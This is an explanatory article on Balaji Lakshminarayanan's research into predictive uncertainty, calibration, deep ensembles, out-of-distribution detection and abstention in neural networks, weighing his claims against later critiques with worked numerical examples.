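# Balaji Lakshminarayanan on predictive uncertainty as a foundation of reliable and safe AI

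## What Lakshminarayanan argues, and the terms he uses

Balaji Lakshminarayanan, a machine-learning researcher at Google DeepMind, mainly studies predictive uncertainty, which is how unsure a model is about a particular output. The models are mostly neural networks, programs that learn from examples how to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as a label. A network usually gives a probability with its label, and users tend to read that probability as confidence. In papers and talks since 2016, Lakshminarayanan and his co-authors have argued that these probabilities tend to be too high on unfamiliar inputs. They think a network used in a clinic or a car should give low confidence where it is likely to be wrong, so that a person or another system can step in.

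Lakshminarayanan took a master's degree at Oregon State University and a PhD at the Gatsby Unit of University College London, according to the biography attached to his talk *Building neural networks that know what they don't know*. At the Gatsby Unit he worked with the machine-learning researcher Yee Whye Teh. His 2016 thesis, listed on dblp's *Balaji Lakshminarayanan* page, took a probabilistic view of decision trees, an older kind of model. He then worked at DeepMind and Google Brain, which Google merged in 2023. Papers from December 2023 and August 2024 give his affiliation as Google DeepMind; the later one is *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024). The alumni list on the University of Oxford's *People* page for Teh's group still has him there as a research scientist, and the page is recent enough to list a newcomer for October 2026. Nearly all his work is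 joint, so the claims in each paper belong to everyone who wrote it.

### The terms

Most of the basic definitions are in Tran, Lakshminarayanan and Snoek (2020), *Practical Uncertainty Estimation and Out-of-Distribution Robustness in Deep Learning*, a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. A model expresses predictive uncertainty when it returns a distribution over possible answers instead of a single answer. A classifier returns a label with a probability ("dog, 0.7"), and a model that estimates a number returns a mean with a variance.

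The slides by Tran and colleagues separate two sources of this uncertainty. Model uncertainty, also called epistemic uncertainty, exists because many different models fit the same training data. For example, if there is a wide gap between a group of red points and a group of blue points, many straight lines can separate the two groups perfectly but disagree about a new point in the gap. More data would rule out most of those lines. Data uncertainty, also called aleatoric uncertainty, comes from noisy labels or measurements and remains however many examples one collects. For example, people may split two to one over which of two similar dog breeds a photograph shows. Collecting photographs of other dogs will not make that photograph any clearer, though a second view of the same dog might help.

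This division fits language models somewhat less well. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) adds ambiguity in the user's request as a source of uncertainty. When a request is ambiguous, asking the user to clarify it would presumably help more than extra training data.

Calibration is agreement between stated confidence and observed accuracy. If a forecaster gives an 80% chance of rain on a hundred days, rain should fall on about eighty of them. Fewer rainy days would mean overconfidence, and more would mean underconfidence. To measure the gap, researchers sort a model's predictions into bins by confidence, compare average confidence with accuracy inside each bin, and average the differences. With n_b predictions in bin b and N in total, the expected calibration error is

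ECE = Σ_b (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

A model with low calibration error can still be uninformative. If three of ten cases are positive and a model gives every case a probability of 0.3, it is perfectly calibrated but can't distinguish the positive cases from the negative ones. For this reason the tutorial also recommends proper scoring rules, which reach their best expected value only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities. One of them, the Brier score, is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. The model that always predicts 0.3 scores 0.21, while a model that gives the three positives a probability of 1 and the other cases a probability of 0 scores 0.

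Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. Google Research's *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* gives the example of medical images from hospitals outside the training set, where staff acquire and process images in subtly different ways. An out-of-distribution (OOD) input comes from a different distribution than the training data. In the simplest case, it belongs to a class absent from that data. Li, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues, in *Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning Workshop (UDL)*, describe a classifier of handwritten digits that may label a picture of a cat as a digit with high confidence.

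Abstention means declining to answer, or passing the case to a person, when the model's confidence is too low. In the tutorial's diagram for eye-disease screening, a case goes to a human when confidence falls below a set threshold.

### The argument, premise by premise

Tran and Lakshminarayanan (2022) state in *Towards Reliability in Deep Learning Systems* that the data a model receives in use rarely match the data it learned from. Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, mention online services whose data change with the time of day, the season and popular trends. The tutorial's examples for self-driving cars are night, weather, construction and a move from city to suburb. The claim is hard to dispute, but it doesn't specify how large the shift is, and the shift may be very small in some uses, such as a fixed camera over a conveyor belt.

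On such data, standard networks make confident mistakes. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, had written more generally that neural networks "tend to produce overconfident predictions". Their remedy, the deep ensemble, averages the predictions of several separately trained networks. Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2019), in *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Machine Learning Models*, noted that a classifier may assign an unfamiliar input to one of its known classes with high confidence, and gave the example of identifying bacteria from genomic sequences. In the tutorial's abstract, Tran and colleagues call deep learning models "bad at signalling failure", and their slides reproduce images that are unrecognizable to people but that a network labelled with more than 99.5% confidence. The premise that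 standard networks are overconfident is empirical, so a better training method could in principle make it false.

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues also argue that if a model's confidence estimates are well calibrated, a user can rely on the model where confidence is high and resort to something else where it is low. Calibration is a property of groups of predictions. A thousand answers at 80% confidence should contain about two hundred errors, but the confidence figure doesn't show which answers are wrong.

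A system that can abstain then fails gracefully. In the 2016 recipe, developers decide what accuracy the application needs, find the confidence threshold above which the model reaches it, and hand everything below the threshold to a human or a simpler model. Ren, Zhao and colleagues (2023) apply the idea to text in *Self-Evaluation Improves Selective Generation in Large Language Models*, where they prefer "I don't know" to a wrong answer. The 2020 tutorial's slogan adapts the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. In the tutorial's version, the useful ones are "some models that know when they are wrong". Here "know" means only that low confidence goes together with error. Graceful failure also requires someone or something to take over the case. A doctor can look at a doubtful scan tomorrow, but a car at speed needs a fallback within a second or so.

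### What a wrong probability costs

A cost table in the tutorial's healthcare slides illustrates these last two steps. It assigns a cost of 10 to missing a disease, 1 to a false alarm, and 0 to a correct answer. If p is the probability that the patient has the disease, clearing the patient has an expected cost of 10p, and flagging the patient has an expected cost of 1 − p. Flagging has the lower expected cost when 1 − p is less than 10p, or when p exceeds 1/11 (about 9%). So a patient who is 85% likely to be healthy should still be flagged, which the label "healthy" alone would not show.

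The system could also refer the patient to a doctor, with an illustrative loss of 0.5 whatever the patient's condition. (The tutorial includes referral in its diagram but doesn't assign it a loss, and a flat 0.5 assumes that the doctor is always right.) Referral has a lower expected loss than clearing the patient when 10p > 0.5, or p > 0.05, and a lower expected loss than flagging when 1 − p > 0.5, or p < 0.5. When p is between 0.05 and 0.5, the system's best option is therefore to abstain by referring the patient.

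| Action | Cost if healthy | Cost if diseased | Expected cost at p = 0.03 | Expected cost at p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 10 | 0.30 | 2.00 |
| Flag | 1 | 0 | 0.97 | 0.80 |
| Refer | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Suppose the model assigns a 0.03 probability of illness to each patient in a group where 20% are ill. At 0.03, clearing appears to have the lowest expected loss, so the system clears everyone in the group. The true expected loss of clearing them is 2.0 per patient, compared with 0.5 for referral, and 200 of every 1,000 such patients go home with an undiagnosed disease. The option to refer doesn't protect them, because the system uses the same faulty probability to decide whether to refer.

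With these numbers, the opposite error does much less harm. A model that predicts 0.2 where the true rate is 0.03 sends the doctor patients it could have cleared, and each one adds an unnecessary loss of 0.2. The model may also rank patients correctly and get only the probabilities wrong. Staff could then repair the rule by moving the threshold, but they would need labelled cases from the new setting to know how far.

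### Useful, important or required?

The example supports the fairly modest claim that bad calibration does measurable harm when some errors are worse than others and a fallback exists. The conclusions in Lakshminarayanan's papers and talks are often stronger, and they vary in strength.

In 2016 he, Pritzel and Blundell called proper uncertainty quantification "crucial for practical applications" because overconfident errors can be harmful or offensive. They cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 research agenda by Amodei and colleagues. In 2019 Ovadia and colleagues cited the same agenda when they called robustness to shifted and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs "necessary for the safe deployment of machine learning". In the next sentence they called calibrated uncertainty "important", so they did not claim that safe deployment is impossible without it.

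Lakshminarayanan's firmest wording about detection dates from December of that year, when he and Ren wrote that successful deployment "requires" a system to tell unfamiliar data from familiar data. "Successful" is a wider and vaguer word than "safe". Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), a team that did not include Lakshminarayanan, used similar language at the time. Their paper, *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describes reliable detection as "increasingly understood to be a precondition for deployment". So others at Google and DeepMind were also making the strong form of the claim.

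Later statements are milder. In the abstract for his 2022 delivery of the talk *Building neural networks that know what they don't know*, Lakshminarayanan calls calibrated estimates important for knowing when to trust a model, "especially for safe deployment" where training and test data can differ. Ren and colleagues begin their 2023 abstract by saying that safe deployment of language models "may benefit" from a reliable way to decide when to abstain, although they return to "important" in their introduction. They may have hedged because methods for free-form text were still unsettled, but that is a guess.

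The milder wording fits the premises better, because they show only that calibrated confidence and abstention are valuable. Showing that they are required would take a further premise, that no other safeguard could do the same job. That premise is plausible in some settings and false in others. For example, if a doctor reads every scan anyway, a hospital can tolerate a badly calibrated model, though it loses most of the labour savings it hoped for.

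### Plex: from uncertainty to reliability

In *Plex*, Tran, Liu and colleagues (2022), with Lakshminarayanan as last author, treat uncertainty as one part of reliability, which they define as a model's ability to work consistently across real-world settings. They borrow the word from reliability engineering, a discipline concerned with risk assessment, testability and fault tolerance. On their account, a reliable model has to represent its own uncertainty, generalize robustly to new scenarios and adapt efficiently to new data.

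Ten types of task test these requirements. The four for uncertainty are calibration, abstention (called selective prediction), detection of inputs from unseen classes (open set recognition), and label uncertainty, where the model's probabilities should match the spread of human opinion. The three for generalization measure performance on familiar data, on inputs that look different (such as drawings of dogs instead of photographs), and on inputs from only a subgroup (such as terriers instead of dogs in general). The three for adaptation are active learning, where the model selects the examples that people should label next; learning from a handful of examples; and staying calibrated after learning from so few. The tasks cover 40 datasets, 14 for fine-tuning and 26 for evaluation on out-of-distribution data.

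Lakshminarayanan and his coauthors want one model to do well on all of this at once, using its ordinary output probabilities and no tuning for individual tasks. They object that earlier methods for open set recognition often improved it but made performance on other tasks worse. Their models, ViT-Plex for images and T5-Plex for text, extend existing pretrained models by combining the predictions of several submodels, with little extra computation, and by replacing the final layer with one that represents uncertainty better.

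Tran and Lakshminarayanan report new best results on many of the 40 datasets, usually against models specialized for a single task. Human raters split about two to one between two dog breeds on one photograph, and ViT-Plex's prediction came within a percentage point of that split. Given a request to set a savings PIN, T5-Plex classified it as concerning a bank account but marked the specific request as unsupported, which lets an assistant offer customer service instead of taking a wrong action. The evidence on abstention is more idealized, because one of its two measures sends every deferred case to an oracle, a stand-in for a human expert who never errs. That measure therefore overstates the performance of any system whose real reviewers are tired or rushed. The largest of these models had one billion parameters, small by the standards of later language models.

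Tran and colleagues distinguish reliability from safety, which they list as a related term alongside robustness, calibration, credibility and trustworthiness. They remark that each of these terms has a broad scope that overlaps with the others. A good score on the ten types of task is therefore evidence of reliability in their sense, but further argument is needed to conclude that a system is safe.

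## Calibrated confidence when the data change

A system that abstains when its confidence is low needs confidence estimates that track its errors. Lakshminarayanan's best-known experiments test whether a network can produce such estimates and whether the estimates remain reliable when the data shift.

### Scoring a probability

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy bin by bin. Suppose a classifier labels 100 photographs. On 60 of them its confidence averages 95%, and it gets 51 right, or 85%. On the other 40 its confidence averages 70%, and it gets 26 right, or 65%. The gaps are 10 and 5 points, so

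ECE = 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08

The result depends partly on where the bin edges fall, because errors in opposite directions cancel inside a bin and a bin with few predictions gives a noisy estimate.

A model can also get a perfect ECE without using its input. Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026), in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, studied networks that make predictions about linked items, such as roads or the atoms of a molecule. On one of their datasets, a baseline that gave every item the same probabilities had an ECE of 0.000, while a trained network had an ECE of 0.079. Anyone choosing by ECE alone would pick the baseline, although it got only 78% of the items right and the trained network got 85%.

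Log loss reverses that choice, with 0.371 for the network and 0.525 for the baseline (lower is better). It is a proper scoring rule, and its formula is

log loss = −log p(correct label)

The loss is 0.11 for a model that gave the correct label a probability of 90%, and 4.6 for one that gave it 1%. The expected loss is lowest when a forecaster announces the true probability. Suppose the true chance of rain is 70%. A forecaster who announces a probability q has an expected loss of −0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q), which is 0.61 for an honest forecast of q = 0.7, 0.69 for a hedged forecast of q = 0.5 and 0.76 for an exaggerated forecast of q = 0.9.

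The Brier score is also proper. It equals the uncertainty in the labels, minus resolution (how well the predictions separate the cases), plus the calibration gap. When three cases in ten are positive, a model that always predicts 0.3 has no calibration gap and no resolution, so its score is just the label uncertainty, 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. A model that separates the positive cases from the negative ones perfectly has a resolution of 0.21, which cancels the label uncertainty.

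### The deep-ensemble recipe

In 2016 the standard way to estimate a neural network's uncertainty was the Bayesian approach of learning a probability distribution over the network's weights instead of a single value for each. Such networks were slow to train and awkward to implement. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues wanted a method that changed ordinary training as little as possible, and proposed one with four steps.

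1. Train each network with a proper scoring rule. Most classifiers already do this, because the usual cross-entropy loss is the log loss. A network that predicts a number needs a second output, so that it gives a variance σ² as well as a mean μ, and it minimizes (log σ²)/2 + (y − μ)²/(2σ²). Raising σ² softens the penalty for a miss but makes the first term larger.
2. Optionally, add adversarial examples. Nudge each input by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the loss, x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss), and train on x′ with the original label. The suggested ε is 1% of the input's range. This smooths the predictions around each training example.
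3. Train M networks this way, five by default. Each one sees the whole training set, but starts from different random weights and receives the examples in a different order.
4. Average their probabilities: p(y|x) = (1/M) Σ p_m(y|x).

The adversarial step mattered least. It helped with handwritten digits, but on a second set of digit images it helped less as the number of networks grew. The team also tried an older way of making the networks differ, training each one on a random resample of the data. This made the results worse, perhaps because a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct examples.

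Disagreement between the networks is supposed to reveal model uncertainty. The networks agree near the training examples but can diverge in the gaps between them, where each prediction depends more on the network's random start. Suppose one network gives "cat" 95% and another gives "dog" 95%, so their average is 50–50. Two networks that each predict 50–50 have the same average, but in that case the photograph itself may be blurry. Entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is, can separate the two cases. The averaged prediction has an entropy of 1 bit in both. When both networks predict 50–50, each prediction also has 1 bit, so disagreement adds nothing. The confident predictions have only 0.29 bits each, and the other 0.71 bits come from the disagreement between them. Researchers commonly treat the entropy due to disagreement as model uncertainty and the individual networks' average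 entropy as data uncertainty.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, a single network's top label was wrong 22.2% of the time, and five networks together were wrong 19.1% of the time. Log loss fell from 0.959 to 0.809, which means the five networks gave the correct label about 16% more probability (as a geometric average). Some of this gain comes from better accuracy, so it isn't clear evidence of better calibration. Ten networks needed twice the computation of five and lowered the error only to 18.7%.

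Lakshminarayanan and colleagues tested unfamiliar data more directly in another experiment, training small networks on handwritten digits and testing them on a mixture of digits and letters. The networks could answer only with digits, so every answer about a letter was wrong and should have had low confidence. The main comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network many times with randomly chosen units switched off and averages the results. It gave some letters high confidence, so its accuracy was low even among its most confident answers. Ensembles did much better, though they can't flag an unfamiliar input when every member confidently gives the same answer. Their members agreed most about the letter I, which looks like a 1.

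### The 2019 benchmark

Ovadia and colleagues also tested shifts more gradual than swapping digits for letters, using 16 kinds of image distortion at 5 intensities each. They compared a plain network, dropout, ensembles of ten, and several approximate Bayesian methods, some of which treated only the last layer as uncertain.

They also included temperature scaling, a correction that is applied after training and takes little computation. It divides the network's raw scores by a single number T before turning them into probabilities. If there are two classes and one leads by 4 points, the network's confidence in that class is 98%. Setting T = 2 reduces the lead to 2 points and the confidence to 88%, but doesn't change the predicted label. Developers choose T using held-out examples that resemble the training data, so it corrects the network's overconfidence on such data. T stays the same when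 the network starts making more mistakes.

The table gives ECE on the distorted versions of two image datasets. CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten classes. A quarter of the distorted versions had an ECE above the "upper quartile" figure.

| Method | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.102 | 0.164 |
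| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.072 | 0.129 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.043 | 0.109 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.032 | 0.053 |

Every method's calibration got worse as the shift increased. Temperature scaling did well under mild distortion but deteriorated quickly as the distortion increased. The ensemble's advantage was largest in the bad cases, though an error of 0.110 still means its confidence was off by 11 percentage points on average. Ensembles of up to 50 networks did somewhat better, but five networks gave most of the gain.

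The ranking of methods varied by dataset. A Bayesian method did best on rotated and shifted digits, but the team struggled to make it work on larger problems. In predicting clicks on a dataset of 37 million online advertisements, temperature scaling had a worse median ECE than no correction (0.113 against 0.097), and the ensemble, at 0.100, was no improvement either. The ensemble had the best Brier score, though, until the simulated shift became severe and dropout overtook it.

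The most discouraging result came from genetic sequences. The networks had learned ten classes of bacteria and were tested on sequences that included sixty more they had never seen. Ensembles again did best, but fewer than 65% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were correct.

So the premise that confidence estimates stay useful when the data change is only partly true. A referral threshold that works on one hospital's scans may give lower accuracy on another's, though an ensemble should make the drop smaller.

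### When two remedies are worse than one

Wen, Jerfel and colleagues (2020) found that combining methods that each improve calibration can make it worse, in *Combining Ensembles and Data Augmentation can Harm your Calibration*, a paper Lakshminarayanan co-authored. They studied Mixup, which blends two training images and their labels, so that the network might learn from an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog. Mixup makes a single network less confident, which usually helps. Averaging several networks also lowers confidence. When the two were combined, the ensemble became underconfident on familiar data.

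The extra caution helped on distorted images, where networks tend to be overconfident. The team tested this on small photographs in 100 classes, using BatchEnsemble, an efficient ensemble whose members share most of their weights. Adding Mixup to the training raised ECE on ordinary test images from 3.0% to 4.2%, but lowered it on distorted ones from 7.1% to 4.8%. A developer who checked only one set of images would have kept or dropped Mixup depending on which set it was.

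The paper's title is broader than its finding, since the harm came from softened labels. The team also found it with label smoothing, which moves a little probability from the correct class to all the others. Flips, crops and other changes that don't change the label combined well with ensembles. To fix the problem, the team checked after each pass through the data which classes the model was overconfident about, and applied Mixup only to those. Cats and dogs received Mixup in more than 80% of the passes, cars and ships in fewer than 10%. ECE fell to 2.4% on ordinary images and 4.4% on distorted ones, with almost no loss of accuracy.

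### Would one larger network do?

Ten networks have ten times as many weights as one, so ensembles may do better merely because they are bigger. Ovadia and colleagues tested this by doubling the number of filters (pattern detectors) in their single networks, and saw no improvement at medium or high shift. But doubling the filters only about quadruples the weights, so the single network was still less than half the size of the ensemble.

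Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, compared ensembles with single networks that performed equally well. An ensemble of four copies of an image classifier and a single wider network had nearly the same Brier score on CIFAR-10, and again on a newly collected, harder test set. The two also tended to improve on the same images. Their gains over a single copy of the classifier had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on the new set.

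Abe and colleagues then tested whether disagreement among an ensemble's members helps detect unfamiliar data beyond what the members' own uncertainty shows. If it did, the members should disagree more about unfamiliar images than about familiar ones, even when the individual members are equally unsure about both. The researchers found almost no difference. Ensembles do disagree more on shifted data overall, but only because their individual members are less sure there.

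Their last argument, about robustness, is that an ensemble did better on shifted data because it was a better model to begin with. Across many single networks, performance on familiar data predicted performance on shifted data quite closely, and ensembles fell on the same trend line.

This objection undermines the idea that disagreement among an ensemble's members measures what the model has yet to learn. It does less damage to the case for using deep ensembles. Abe and colleagues accept that an ensemble beats its own members, and they note that training a single network to match it isn't always easy. The result is harmless to Lakshminarayanan's wider argument, and perhaps even welcome, because that argument depends on good confidence estimates, which needn't come from several networks.

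### What disagreement measures

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, proved a version of this objection for a simplified kind of network, in which the features are random and only the last layer is trained. When such models have more features than training examples, the average of infinitely many of them makes the same predictions as one infinitely wide model. The spread among the members at a given input is then the expected squared distance between a member's prediction and the infinitely wide model's, so it measures how far the prediction would move if the model were enlarged. This matches a standard Bayesian measure of uncertainty only under special assumptions about the features, and the three researchers urge caution in safety-critical uses. It is less certain how much of the theorem applies to real networks,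 which also learn their features.

If disagreement reflects missing capacity, it should shrink as networks grow. Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, observed this in digit classifiers. Wider networks disagreed less on both familiar and unfamiliar images, while their accuracy stayed about the same. Kirsch tentatively suggests that a wide network already averages over many smaller ones inside itself, and splitting large vision models into parts did recover some of the lost disagreement. Disagreement among the wider networks still distinguished pictures of clothing from digits slightly better than disagreement among the narrower ones. It could therefore still be used to rank inputs, but its values were lower, so a threshold carried over from a smaller model would be too high.

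Jain and Bates (2025), in *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty*, are more favourable to deep ensembles. They retrained networks with different random seeds and on randomly reweighted versions of the training data, to see which made predictions vary more. On photographs, skin lesions and news articles, reweighting produced only about 0.2 to 0.55 times as much variation as changing the seed. Deep ensembles vary only the seed, so on this account they capture the larger part of model uncertainty. Jain and Bates infer that a bigger ensemble may reduce uncertainty more than extra data would. This fits poorly with the usual definition of model uncertainty as uncertainty that more data would remove, and it suggests that the term covers at least two things. Their proofs assume that the network can represent the truth exactly, which they admit is doubtful for deep networks.

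Ensembles failed most clearly on the graph networks that Vieira and colleagues tested in 2026. Five-network ensembles gave the correct class less than 1% more probability than a single network did, compared with roughly 20% in the classic image experiments. The networks in each ensemble had different weights but made nearly identical predictions. Vieira and colleagues attribute this to the design of graph networks, which pushes neighbouring items towards similar predictions and so leaves little room for the networks' predictions to differ. In a test on traffic speeds, the ensemble had a log loss of 2.39, worse than the 1.37 of a baseline that didn't use its input. A Bayesian version of the same kind of network scored 1.32, so the design doesn't rule out useful uncertainty estimates.

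### The cost at present sizes

Computation and storage grow in proportion to the number of networks, which was tolerable for the image classifiers of 2019. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) still ranks deep ensembles among the top methods for predictive uncertainty, but notes that training them is often impractical for large models. None of the experiments above involved several separately trained copies of a frontier language model, so they don't show how much such copies would disagree.

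BatchEnsemble reduces the number of weights an ensemble needs. All members share one weight matrix per layer, and each member rescales it with two short vectors of its own. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need a million shared weights plus 8,000 of their own, while four separate networks would need four million. In robustness tests by Abe and colleagues, BatchEnsemble fell on the same trend line as ordinary single networks.

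## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and declining to answer

Ensembles still made confident predictions about bacteria absent from their training data, which is a reason to test separately for unfamiliar inputs before relying on a classifier. One old idea is to train a generative model, which learns how likely each input is, and refuse to classify any input with a very low likelihood. Lakshminarayanan helped show that this method can fail badly.

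### Likelihood can point the wrong way

Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow, a generative model that computes exact likelihoods, on the animal and vehicle images of CIFAR-10. They then tested it on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs, and found that it assigned these a higher likelihood than the CIFAR-10 test images. The house numbers averaged 2.389 bits per dimension and the CIFAR-10 test images 3.464, where a lower figure means a likelier image. Each image has 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels in three colours), so the gap is about 3,300 bits per image. A system that rejected unlikely images would therefore have rejected the CIFAR-10 images and accepted the house numbers.

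A model trained on clothing pictures likewise gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood than clothing, and two other kinds of generative model behaved the same way. The effect isn't symmetric, since a Glow model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images a higher likelihood than house numbers.

Part of the explanation is that an input can have a high density without being typical. If you draw 3,072 numbers from a standard bell curve, the list with the highest density is all zeros, but a random draw will practically never come near it. Images with little variation can likewise have a high density without being typical. For a simplified version of Glow, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the gap to the two datasets' means and variances and the model's curvature. They advised against using such densities for detection until researchers understand them better. In 2019 Ren, Lakshminarayanan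 and others got better results by comparing an input's likelihood under the original model with its likelihood under a second, "background" model.

### Distance awareness

A classifier's confidence has a different weakness. It depends mostly on how far an input lies from the boundary between classes, and that boundary extends well beyond the training data. A photo of an airplane that lies far from the boundary on the "dog" side may therefore receive a higher confidence score than a photo of a real dog.

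Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, with Lakshminarayanan as last author, wanted uncertainty to rise with distance from the training data. They start from the fact that a model has no evidence about labels outside its training domain, and ask which prediction has the best worst case. For the Brier score and log loss, the answer is

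p(y|x) = p_learned(y|x) × P(familiar) + p_uniform(y) × P(unfamiliar)

For example, suppose a cat–dog classifier gives "dog" 95%, but the chance that the input is familiar is 20%. The predicted probability of "dog" should then be 0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.59. This formula needs the probability that the input is familiar, and distance from the training data is a stand-in for that.

Their method, SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process), makes two changes to an ordinary network:

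1. It replaces the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model whose variance grows as an input moves away from the training examples.
2. It limits how much the earlier layers can distort distances, because the last layer only sees their output. Without a limit, those layers could put an airplane right on top of the dogs. Spectral normalization does this by scaling down any weight matrix that stretches its input too much.

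The second change relies on the structure of modern networks, in which each block adds a correction to its input. If the correction changes by at most a fraction α of any change in the input, the distance between two outputs of the block is between 1 − α and 1 + α times the distance between their inputs. These limits multiply across blocks, so with α = 0.5, ten blocks could shrink a distance to about a thousandth of its original size. The guarantee is therefore loose for deep networks, and the evidence for SNGP is mainly experimental.

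The next table gives results for networks trained on CIFAR-10. Detection scores are areas under the precision–recall curve, where a perfect detector scores 1. CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in 100 other classes, is the harder test.

| Method | Detecting SVHN | Detecting CIFAR-100 | ECE on distorted images | Milliseconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 0.781 | 0.835 | 0.153 | 3.91 |
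| Ensemble of ten | 0.964 | 0.888 | 0.087 | 38.10 |
| SNGP | 0.990 | 0.905 | 0.090 | 6.25 |

SNGP detected unfamiliar inputs better than the ensemble and was about as well calibrated on distorted images, with a sixth of the running time. The ensemble was more accurate on those images (77.9% against 74.6%). On CIFAR-100, the new last layer alone scored 0.887 and spectral normalization alone scored 0.859, so most of the gain came from the last layer.

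### Near and far

Telling house numbers from animals is a far-OOD task, and several methods do it almost perfectly. Near-OOD tasks, where the new classes resemble the old ones, are harder and probably closer to what a clinic would encounter. Researchers usually measure performance by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher "unfamiliar" score than a randomly chosen familiar one, so random guessing gets 50%.

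*Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan, 2021) raised the best AUROC for detecting CIFAR-10 images with a network trained on CIFAR-100 from 85% to 96%. It used a Vision Transformer, a large image network, that had first been trained on a much bigger collection of labelled photographs. Each image's score was the Mahalanobis distance from its internal representation to the nearest class, which adjusts for how the classes spread out. Using the network's highest class probability instead gave 92%, so the earlier training accounts for most of the improvement. The three researchers also scored about 96% when they tried the task themselves.

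In genomics the same approach raised the AUROC only from 66% to 77%. Adding known examples of the outliers helped a lot. One image per unfamiliar class brought the CIFAR score to 98.7%, and ten examples per class brought the genomics score to 86%. Such examples are useful to a hospital that keeps seeing the same unexpected condition, but it has none when the first case arrives. The image result also depends on what "unfamiliar" means. A network already trained on a huge range of labelled photographs has presumably seen cars and horses, even if they were not among its final 100 classes.

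### Unusual inputs and likely errors

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that the problem is more fundamental than the choice of score. A classifier trained on cats and dogs learns whatever separates cats from dogs. Its training doesn't require it to learn what separates both from airplanes, so it may confidently label an airplane with a few doglike features "dog". Uncertainty about which label fits is different from uncertainty about whether the input belongs to the training distribution.

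They show that a network can be uncertain about familiar inputs and confident about unfamiliar ones. Many ImageNet photographs are familiar but contain several objects, so a network is rightly unsure which label to give. Uncertainty scores separated these from unfamiliar images with an AUROC of only about 0.6. Networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about familiar images. When thresholds on the uncertainty scores were set to accept 95% of familiar images, they also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones, averaged over many networks and datasets.

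Distance in the network's internal representation has a similar problem. A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks placed dogs among the cats, and the Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, barely above chance. Larger networks learn more features, which helps, but even the largest one tested had more than 5% error that no score based on its features could remove.

Li and colleagues also argue against using model uncertainty, and therefore deep ensembles, to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited data from the familiar classes, only one model would fit and model uncertainty would disappear, so even a perfect measure of it couldn't detect the unfamiliar objects that still exist. Their point about generative models is consistent with the 2018 result. Detection depends on how much more likely an input is under the other distribution than under the training distribution,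 and a model of the training data alone can't provide that ratio.

This objection weakens the claim that deployment requires detecting unfamiliar inputs more than it weakens the claim that deployment benefits from good confidence estimates. Abstention needs a warning of error, and an unusual input is only one cause of error. A network with low confidence on a crowded photograph is a poor detector of unfamiliar inputs, but it is right to refer the photograph to a person. A noisy scan from a new hospital is out of distribution, but there is no need to refer it if the network classifies it correctly. The airplane confidently labeled "dog" is a failure of both detection and abstention, because the label is wrong and the high confidence gives no warning. The objection also shows that confidence estimates will miss some errors that look obvious to people.

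### The probability of a whole text

Language models generate text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, with a probability for each. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole text, but using it as a confidence score penalizes longer answers. Ten tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of 35%, and thirty have 4%, though the longer answer needn't be any worse. Averaging over tokens corrects for length, but the result still measures how expected the wording is, so a popular misconception can score highly.

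The score also becomes a worse guide to quality on unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, Ren, Luo, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues (2022) tested a model trained to summarize BBC articles. They scored its summaries by perplexity, which is low when the model gives its own output a high average probability per token. The rank correlation between low perplexity and human ratings of the summaries was 0.256 on BBC articles but 0.068 on chat dialogues. Perplexity tended to be slightly lower on CNN and Daily Mail articles than on BBC articles, so it detected the unfamiliar articles slightly worse than chance (AUROC 0.424). A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted".

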